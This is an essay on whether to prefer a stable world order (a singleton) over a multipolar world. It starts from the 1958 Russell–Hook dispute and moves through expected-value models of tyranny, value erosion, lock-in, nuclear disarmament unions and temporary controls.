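### Russell and Hook on nuclear war and communist rule

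In 1958, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook had a dispute in the American magazine *The New Leader*, and a central question was whether terrible regimes eventually end. According to BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of the Bertrand Russell Archives, Hook opened the dispute in April with "Foreign Policy for Survival", and by July Russell was defending the "Freedom to Survive" and Hook was answering with "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Both men restated their views in the next few years.

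In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell wrote that Hook thought Soviet rule over the world so dreadful that it would be better for humanity to cease to exist. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive, it may be immensely better than the past. His example was the Mongol Empire, horrible under Genghis Khan and admirable under Kublai Khan only a generation later. He conceded that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples. Russell rested his case on hope, which he admitted was "not a logical argument", though he expected most people to find it convincing.

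Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, is more confident. He argues that even if communism is as bad as its worst enemies believe, later generations could still improve it, since "while men continue to exist, improvement is possible." He adds that past tyrannies have all been reformed or swept away in time.

Russell also thought a nuclear war could not bring liberty to anyone, because even in the best case the survivors would live under harsh governments that rationed every necessity. When the American revolutionary Patrick Henry asked for liberty or death, by contrast, his death might have helped others become free. Russell also objected that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel.

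Russell also argued that an accidental war was unlikely in any given month but almost certain over the years that people expected the Cold War to last. American radar operators had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers had taken off before anyone noticed the error. No accidental war happened, but that is only weak evidence against him. Even at a risk of 5% per year, the world would have had about a one in four chance of getting from 1961 to 1989 without one.

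Hook disputed Russell's account of the choice. In a magazine symposium, *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) argued that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. If war came anyway, he thought it dogmatic to predict that it would destroy all life. He also doubted that surrender would bring safety, because a nuclear-armed China might be less peaceful towards the Soviet Union than the West had been, and people in the West could end up "both Red and Dead". China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969. Surrender to one bloc might therefore have left the world multipolar, with much of the old risk and less freedom.

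So the two men disagreed mostly about facts: how likely war was, what it would do and whether surrender would prevent it. But Hook also objected to ranking survival first. He argued that if a nuclear holocaust is the greatest evil, it makes no difference whether the tyrant is Stalin or the milder Khrushchev, so people who hold that view have no reason to mention that Stalin is dead. Nor would it matter whether a war of resistance was just. A survival-first rule does imply this. Hook thought it immoral to sacrifice every decent human value to Soviet threats. He also attacked the related doctrine that "right" and "wrong" mean nothing unless some people are certain to survive. He compared it to saying that when a ship seems lost with everyone aboard, anything is permitted in the rush for the lifeboats. He noticed, too, that some people who preferred survival on any terms warned that the survivors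 of a nuclear war would envy the dead, which implies that some lives are worse than none.

### Whether Russell needed tyranny to pass

Russell preferred communist rule to extinction because it leaves room for improvement, so he did not hold the rule that Hook attacked. *The Quick and the Dead*, a 1958 editorial in the magazine *Worldview*, similarly describes Russell's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as holding that the West must be willing to risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union to avoid annihilation.

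His earlier views fit this reading, since he was willing to fight tyranny as long as humanity would survive. In an October 1945 magazine article, he wrote that he would prefer the chaos of a war fought with atomic bombs to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. Such a war would not have killed everyone, since very few bombs existed. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, Russell (1959) acknowledges that when only the United States had the bomb, he thought it worth threatening the Soviet Union with war to bring atomic weapons under international control. He says he had always aimed to prevent a war in which both sides could cause a worldwide disaster.

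Russell's preference for survival depends on tyranny eventually ending. Suppose each century of tyranny is worth −v, humanity doesn't go extinct under it, and when it ends humanity returns to the multipolar world of the running example, which is worth 99v. Survival is then better than extinction if the tyranny lasts less than 99 centuries on average. A tyranny that lasted three centuries, like an average empire, would subtract 3v and leave 99v to come. Even a thousand-year tyranny, the kind to which Caplan gave a 5% probability on Econlib, would subtract only 10v. Russell's preference is therefore very robust if tyrannies last about as long as they have in the past.

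Even a small chance that the tyranny would be permanent overturns Russell's conclusion. If it might last as long as the example's singleton, at −v per century, a 1% chance of that outcome lowers the expected value by about 100v, slightly more than the 95v that the other 99% adds. To keep his conclusion, someone would have to be more than 99% sure that the tyranny would end, or believe that life under it was better than nothing. Russell's weaker claim, that we do not know the future, no longer helps, because it is equally a reason to think the tyranny might last. Nor can anyone who argues for a singleton because it would be stable rely on the history of tyrannies, as Russell could in 1958.

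Hook had already given reasons why a world dictatorship might not end. Resistance movements under Hitler had benefited from countries that were still free or still hostile to him, and a world dictatorship would leave no such countries. A communist government would organize its own underground to destroy the real one. And a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to obliterate any community that refused to hand over its rebels. Hook predicted that people would then use the original argument for surrender against the rebels, saying that nobody could survive a refusal, so the rebels should give themselves up to save the innocent.

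Under any survival-first rule, people accept whatever improves their chance of survival. If they are known to follow such a rule, anyone who can threaten their survival can demand anything, and can make another demand afterwards. The rule therefore sets no lower limit on the quality of life under the resulting order, though a ruler might choose to demand less than they could.

Hook's two warnings about surrender are in tension, however. A communist world divided between Moscow and Beijing could have ended in nuclear war, but neither government would have had the monopoly that makes a tyranny permanent. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 fits Russell's claim that tyrannies pass, but it does not show that a communist world state would also have fallen, because the Soviet government had richer and freer rivals throughout its existence and a world state would have had none.

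### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for this kind of choice in his 1980 paper "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice". If the United States disarmed alone, the Soviet Union would be fairly likely to dominate the world. Keeping its weapons carried a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war. Kavka thought nobody could put reliable numbers on the probabilities or on how bad each disaster would be, but people could say which was more likely.

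Under his disaster avoidance principle, someone in this position should choose the option least likely to lead to disaster. The principle applies only if the possible disasters are comparably bad. He concluded that it favoured keeping the weapons.

Suppose disarming carries a 30% chance of Soviet domination and deterrence carries a 5% chance of nuclear war. Kavka's principle recommends deterrence. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, recommends disarming. Maximizing expected value favors disarming only if the war would be more than six times as bad as domination.

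Like the survival argument, Kavka's principle puts avoiding disaster first, but it counts permanent subjection as a disaster alongside extinction. It gives strange results for the singleton that has a 10% chance of being terrible. Over 100,000 years, the chance of either extinction or a terrible order is about 59% with the singleton and 99.996% without it, so the principle favours the singleton even though the singleton's expected value is negative. If the more likely outcome, a future worth 0.1v per century, also counts as a disaster, then disaster is certain with the singleton, and the principle favours the multipolar world, where the chance of disaster is 0.004 percentage points lower. Maxipok's recommendation can reverse in the same way, depending on where its threshold is set.

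Restricting the principle to comparable disasters prevents the first of these results. Ten thousand centuries, each worth −v, are about a hundred times as bad as losing a future worth 99v, so the principle does not apply. It is suited to a choice between extinction and an order that is about as bad as extinction. When one possible disaster is a long future worse than nothing, the choice has to depend on how much worse that future is.

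### Worse than what?

All these comparisons hold v constant, which assumes that a multipolar world that survived would stay about as good as it is now. Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it might not. He describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition moves the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that this should happen.

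Something similar could happen to minds that run on computers, if they come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Because they could copy and modify themselves, competition would quickly favour whichever versions worked hardest, whether out of joy or fear. Traits that did not help would disappear, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds might stop being conscious because consciousness had no economic use. Competition could settle into a pattern that lasts indefinitely, or it could change what people value, so that even if they later gained control of the future, they would choose differently than they would now.

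Current prosperity may hide this danger. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive, so they can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. If growth eventually stops and populations keep rising, that surplus could disappear. Technology also changes too fast for competition to eliminate every institution that performs poorly, but that pace may not last.

Russell thought the Cold War was already having such an effect on the West. He pointed to American laws against membership of the Communist Party, to congressional committees that demanded the names of people's friends, and to the British government's friendship with dictatorships in Spain and Portugal. He wrote that as the rivalry grew tenser, people would think more such acts justified in the cause of liberty. His examples support Assadi's mechanism, but many of these practices ended while the rivalry continued, which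 shows that erosion can be reversed.

Assadi uses "value erosion", a term he credits to Allan Dafoe, for an unchosen future that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Even slow erosion could greatly strengthen the case for a singleton. In an earlier example, the multipolar world had a 30% chance of becoming safe after ten centuries, and the break-even quality was 56%. If the value of life there also fell by 1% each century, the break-even quality would be only about 1%, because the safe centuries that made the multipolar world attractive would be nearly worthless by the time they came. If the value levelled off at half of v, the break-even quality would be about 28%. If competition made life worse than nothing, the multipolar world's long survival would count against it.

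It is unclear whether competition would do this. Assadi defines an evolutionary future by the absence of choice and leaves the question of how good or bad it would be to later work. The present world is largely a product of competition and contains many good things. Assadi argues only that winning and being good are different properties, so it would be strange if they always coincided.

Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a society ignore its competitors. For example, some islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life for thousands of years because no farmers could reach them. If such a future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. If each has a 70% chance of being missing, given that the ones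 before it are missing, that probability is at least 34%. To get below 1% with equal chances, each would have to be about 21% or lower. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers, and both figures leave out the possibility that humanity goes extinct first.

A singleton is therefore only one remedy, and Assadi doubts that anyone can apply it safely. He suspects that deliberate efforts would achieve little, because people who think competition drives history should doubt that decision-makers can redirect it. Pushing for a world government would also raise the risk of global tyranny. He quotes Caplan's point that "avoid all change" is an easier rule for a world state to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. If that is right, a state that neglects its subjects' welfare may be easier to keep stable than one that tries to improve it, and the terrible outcomes in the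 earlier gamble would last longer than the tolerable ones.

Assadi suggests that coordination between independent powers may be more promising than world government. But if rivals relied on machines to enforce their treaties, each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly let a country pass off fake warheads as real ones. The winning program did this by changing how much of the data it analysed.

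### Losing moral progress

A singleton could prevent erosion and still lose something important, even if life under it was pleasant. A stable world order that began in 1800 might have made slavery permanent, since slavery was legal in much of the world and many of the order's designers would have considered slavery tolerable. People today may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing it, so an order that seems only 5% worse than the alternative by present standards could be far worse by better ones.

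How much could be lost depends partly on whether there are moral facts that people can discover. If there are, Assadi notes, future generations might come to understand them as well as they understand physics. The best possible future could also be many times better than a good one. A singleton that stopped moral inquiry could then lose most of the future's value without making anyone's life worse than it is today. If there are no such facts, careful reflection might still lead people towards shared values, but different methods of reflection could give different answers, and it would be harder to say what had been lost.

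The survivalist can reply that extinction would also end moral progress. Russell made the same point when he wrote that neither side in the Cold War could build its ideal society on a world of corpses. The reply is strong if the multipolar world stays dangerous. Suppose freedom of inquiry gives that world a 20% chance of soon discovering how to make every later century ten times as good. This raises the expected value of a century from v to 2.8v and that of the whole future from 99v to 277v, but the singleton is still worth having if its centuries are at least about 6% as good as present ones. If the multipolar world also has a 30% chance of becoming safe, the same chance of discovery raises the break-even quality from 56% to about 156%, so a singleton that kept life exactly as it is now would be worse in expectation than the multipolar world.

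The reply also assumes that the survivors can still improve. Russell expected their rulers to fall, so he could say that improvement was possible as long as people existed. If the order is permanent and closed to new moral arguments, its subjects may have better ideas than their rulers but never be able to act on them. The survivalist can still defend such an order by arguing that life under it is good, but cannot claim that it keeps progress possible.

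Waiting is one way to reduce the loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends postponing irreversible decisions where possible and encouraging moral reflection and debate first, perhaps with help from AI systems that can produce new ethical arguments. In the running example, each century of waiting carries a 1% chance of extinction, so waiting is worthwhile if a century of debate would make the singleton's values about 1% better. If the hazard rate is one in six, the values would have to become about 20% better. The competition that Assadi describes would continue in the meantime, and a century of it might make people's values worse before they choose.

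## Whether low risk requires fixed values

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a singleton would keep the values it had when it took power. But preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic requires control over weapons and laboratories, not obviously over religion, family life, the economy or people's moral beliefs. If a singleton could keep the hazard rate low while leaving people free to change those things, bad initial values would matter much less, because its subjects could improve them.

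### A singleton that only keeps the peace

Bostrom thinks a singleton need not be rigid, unimaginative or eager to expand its powers, though large bureaucracies often are. One that enforced only background security might even encourage variety among its inhabitants, if that helped it achieve its goals. The idea of a singleton with such limited powers is almost as old as nuclear weapons. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes early "minimal world federalists" who wanted a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons and no other powers.

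Even a singleton limited to security might have to overrule some values. Bostrom (2019) considers a technology that would let one malicious person start a pandemic that killed billions. A single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution guaranteed privacy, would put everyone else at risk. He compares such a country, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates. The singleton would have to make that country comply.

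How much such an authority must overrule people depends on how easily they could destroy civilization. If the only weapons that could do so need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors can watch the material and mostly leave people alone. Deudney estimates that the world's stock of these materials would roughly fill a high school gymnasium. If anyone with a laboratory could do the same damage, the authority would have to watch every laboratory, and people who valued privacy or independent research would lose a lot.

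### An order with approved ways to change

An order can also be very stable and still let its values change. In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that resists all but a few kinds of change that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The AI enforcers that could preserve a dictator's wishes for millions of years could instead preserve an electoral system, by blocking coups and fraud and carrying out whatever the voters decided. Such a society would probably still hold elections in a million years, though nobody could predict what it would value.

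Some permanence may be necessary to keep values open to revision. If nothing restrains the competition for power, one faction may eventually win and make its own values permanent. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox": people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The voters would also have to be kept from abolishing elections for good, because even a 1% chance per century of their doing so would probably end elections within ten thousand years. An open order therefore has to fix at least one value, the freedom to revise the others.

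In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to keep the world debating its values for centuries, could also impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. AI enforcers that refused to cancel an election would offer some protection, but only if their makers had solved how to make them loyal, which is just as hard for a democratic constitution as for a dictator's.

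### Mutual restraint without a world state

Deudney would avoid central power altogether. In his plan, states disarm in steps until none has a nuclear weapon ready to use. They first inventory all fissile material and stop producing plutonium. They then dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild them, at heavily defended sites that are alike in every member state and open to the others' inspectors. A state that cheated would know that its rivals could rebuild too.

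Rebuilding would take time, which would allow more checks on any decision to use the weapons. More than one authority would have to agree, and states would write matching limits into their constitutions. Leaders who broke the rules could face criminal charges. The union would have almost no forces of its own, and members could withdraw.

Because the union would regulate only the most destructive technologies, its members could differ on nearly everything else. It would still ask them to share some practices, including school lessons on the effects of nuclear war and oaths of allegiance by their leaders. Deudney also suggests an occasional test explosion in a remote place, with the officials responsible for nuclear weapons sitting as close as is safe. He wants open laboratories, an idea of the physicist Niels Bohr, so that states cannot develop weapons in secret. Open laboratories would help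 prevent arms races, but they could increase the danger from individuals by giving them access to the same research.

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the international relations scholar Campbell Craig argues that such a union would either fail or turn into a state. Nuclear weapons are easy to hide and even a few can be decisive, so no government will disarm unless it is certain that the others have. In 1946, when the United States was considering international control of atomic weapons, its Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee against cheating was not enough. The plan the United States then took to the United Nations let the Security Council act against suspected violators, and no member could veto the action. The Soviet Union had already begun an atomic project, so agreeing would have exposed it to such action. Craig concludes that only a body with a monopoly on war-making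 weapons could give every state the certainty it needs.

Deudney's rebuilding sites partly address this, because a hidden bomb is less useful against rivals who can soon make their own. But even if Craig is right, his argument supports one authority over weapons, not one set of values. He thinks that China and Russia would reject any liberal order led by the United States, so a world state could form only through compromise among the great powers. Its founders would have to tolerate one another's political systems. But each government might demand permanent protection for its own system as a condition of joining, which would lock in several sets of values instead of one.

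The union's main weakness in keeping the hazard low is that members have the right to withdraw. Suppose nine nuclear states join and each has a 5% chance per century of leaving. The chance that at least one leaves in a given century is about 37%. If such a departure has a 1% chance of leading to extinction, and nothing else threatens humanity, the hazard rate is about 0.37% per century. That is well below the 1% of the multipolar world in the running example but far above the singleton's 0.01%. If states could form the union without any transition risk, it would give humanity a better chance of survival than the singleton over periods of up to 19,000 years, and a worse chance over longer periods. The break-even quality of the singleton would rise from 2% to about 5%.

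Jebari and Adler consider voluntary unions and world states "quite similar" as ways to reduce extinction risk. They may be similar while they last, but recent history suggests that voluntary restraint is fragile. Deudney notes that arms control between the United States and Russia has been unravelling since about 2000, and that the United States withdrew from several landmark treaties. He blames the states for giving up on measures that were working. We should expect the same problem in a union that depends on its members' continued commitment.

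### What openness costs in survival

The case for fixing values is that any way of changing them is also a way of weakening the safeguards. A group that wanted forbidden weapons could try to win elections or corrupt the process of moral reflection. People who had never known a catastrophe might also sincerely conclude that the inspections were pointless. Craig similarly argues that even if everyone came to find nuclear weapons abhorrent, as some hope, nothing would stop them from changing their minds later.

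Suppose openness raises the singleton's hazard rate from 0.01% to 0.02% per century. The survival figures in this table include the 50% transition risk.

| | Closed order | Open order |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per century | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Expected duration, once established | 9,999 centuries | 4,999 centuries |
| Chance of surviving 100,000 years | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of surviving 1 million years | 18% | 7% |

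The open order lasts half as long on average, so openness is worth choosing on expected value only if it at least doubles the value of an average century. This condition is demanding but not absurd. In the earlier example, free inquiry had a 20% chance of making every later century ten times as good, which raised the average to 2.8 times its original value. A strict survival-first rule excludes openness however much better it would make life.

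If openness adds a risk a to an order's hazard rate s, the average century has to become about 1 + a/s times as good to compensate. The same added risk therefore requires a larger improvement in a safer order. If openness added a risk of 0.01%, life would have to be 10% better in an order whose hazard rate was 0.1%, but 11 times as good in one whose rate was 0.001%.

Most of that loss comes from leaving values open to change forever. If the order left its values open for ten thousand years and then fixed them, its chance of surviving to any later date would fall by only about 1%. On expected value, those years of debate would be worthwhile if they made later centuries about 1% better.

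This resembles the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity first make itself safe, then debate its values before doing anything irreversible. EA Forum's *Long reflection* mentions the objection that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that treating them as separate stages may make no sense. A ban on settling space, for example, would postpone an irreversible choice but leave everyone exposed to any disaster that struck the Earth.

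The calculation also includes only the risk that openness adds, though openness could remove some too. Suppose a closed order's inability to correct its mistakes accounted for 0.02 percentage points of its hazard rate. If openness removed that risk and added 0.01 points of its own, the open order would be safer, and would be the better choice even under a survival-first rule. An order could get much of this benefit by revising its methods, such as how it inspects laboratories, while keeping its aims fixed. Openness to changing its values would make people safer mainly if those values were the source of the danger, as in a regime that cared too little whether its subjects survived.

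A constitution could make it less risky to leave values open to change by letting voters change ordinary laws but requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to the safeguards. If each of four bodies had an independent 10% chance per century of being taken over by people who wanted to dismantle the safeguards, the chance of all four being taken over in the same century would be 0.01%. The real chance could be higher, because supporters of a single popular ideology could take over all four at once. The arrangement would also make good changes harder. If each body had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a needed repair, the repair would fail about 34% of the time.

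### Controls that expire

Strong controls could instead last only as long as the danger. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling space, and renewal clauses for treaties on matters such as space resources and the rights of digital minds. Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. Requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate would reduce that risk. He adds that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being started in a crisis.

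In the Strong World Government case, the government prevents a one-off 1% risk but causes a permanent 5% loss. If it were due to dissolve once the danger had passed, it would be worth having on expected value as long as the chance of it staying permanently was below about 20%. If staying would destroy half the value of the future, the limit would be 2%.

Hanson doubts that a temporary regime would end. In the Overcoming Bias post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he predicts that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever.

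A renewal clause reverses the default, so the controls end unless people vote to keep them. Suppose the five members of a council vote independently. Each has a 90% chance of voting to keep the controls while the danger lasts, and an 80% chance of voting to end them after it has passed. The table shows how often a single council vote gives the wrong result.

| Voting rule | Controls end too early | Controls continue after the danger |
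|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to end them | 0.001% | 67% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five must agree to renew them | 41% | 0.03% |

Majority voting avoids the worst of both errors, but the chance of an error grows with each vote. If the council votes every ten years, it has an 8% chance of ending the controls too early at some point in a dangerous century.

None of these rules matters if the authority ignores the vote. A treaty between independent states can lapse because each state has the power to stop complying. A singleton can block any threat to its supremacy, including a vote to dissolve it, so its powers would lapse only if its leaders were willing or its enforcers refused to keep serving them. AI could make such a refusal more likely. The institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe pursue their values until something outside stops them, or until those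 values imply that they should stop. Founders could therefore build AI enforcers whose goals included standing down on a set date, and which resisted any change to those goals. But a permanent order requires the same technology, so founders who could build such enforcers could choose permanence instead.

Someone would also have to decide when the danger was over. A fixed date might come too soon, while a rule that the controls last "as long as necessary" would leave the decision to people with a reason to keep finding new dangers. Ending the controls could be irreversible too. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if many independent groups set off into space in different directions, global coordination might become permanently impossible.

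Temporary controls make sense only if the danger is temporary. If a multipolar world would always be dangerous, as the survival argument assumes, the controls could never safely end. If the danger would pass within a few centuries, temporary controls could provide most of the safety of a permanent singleton, and the case for a permanent one would largely disappear.
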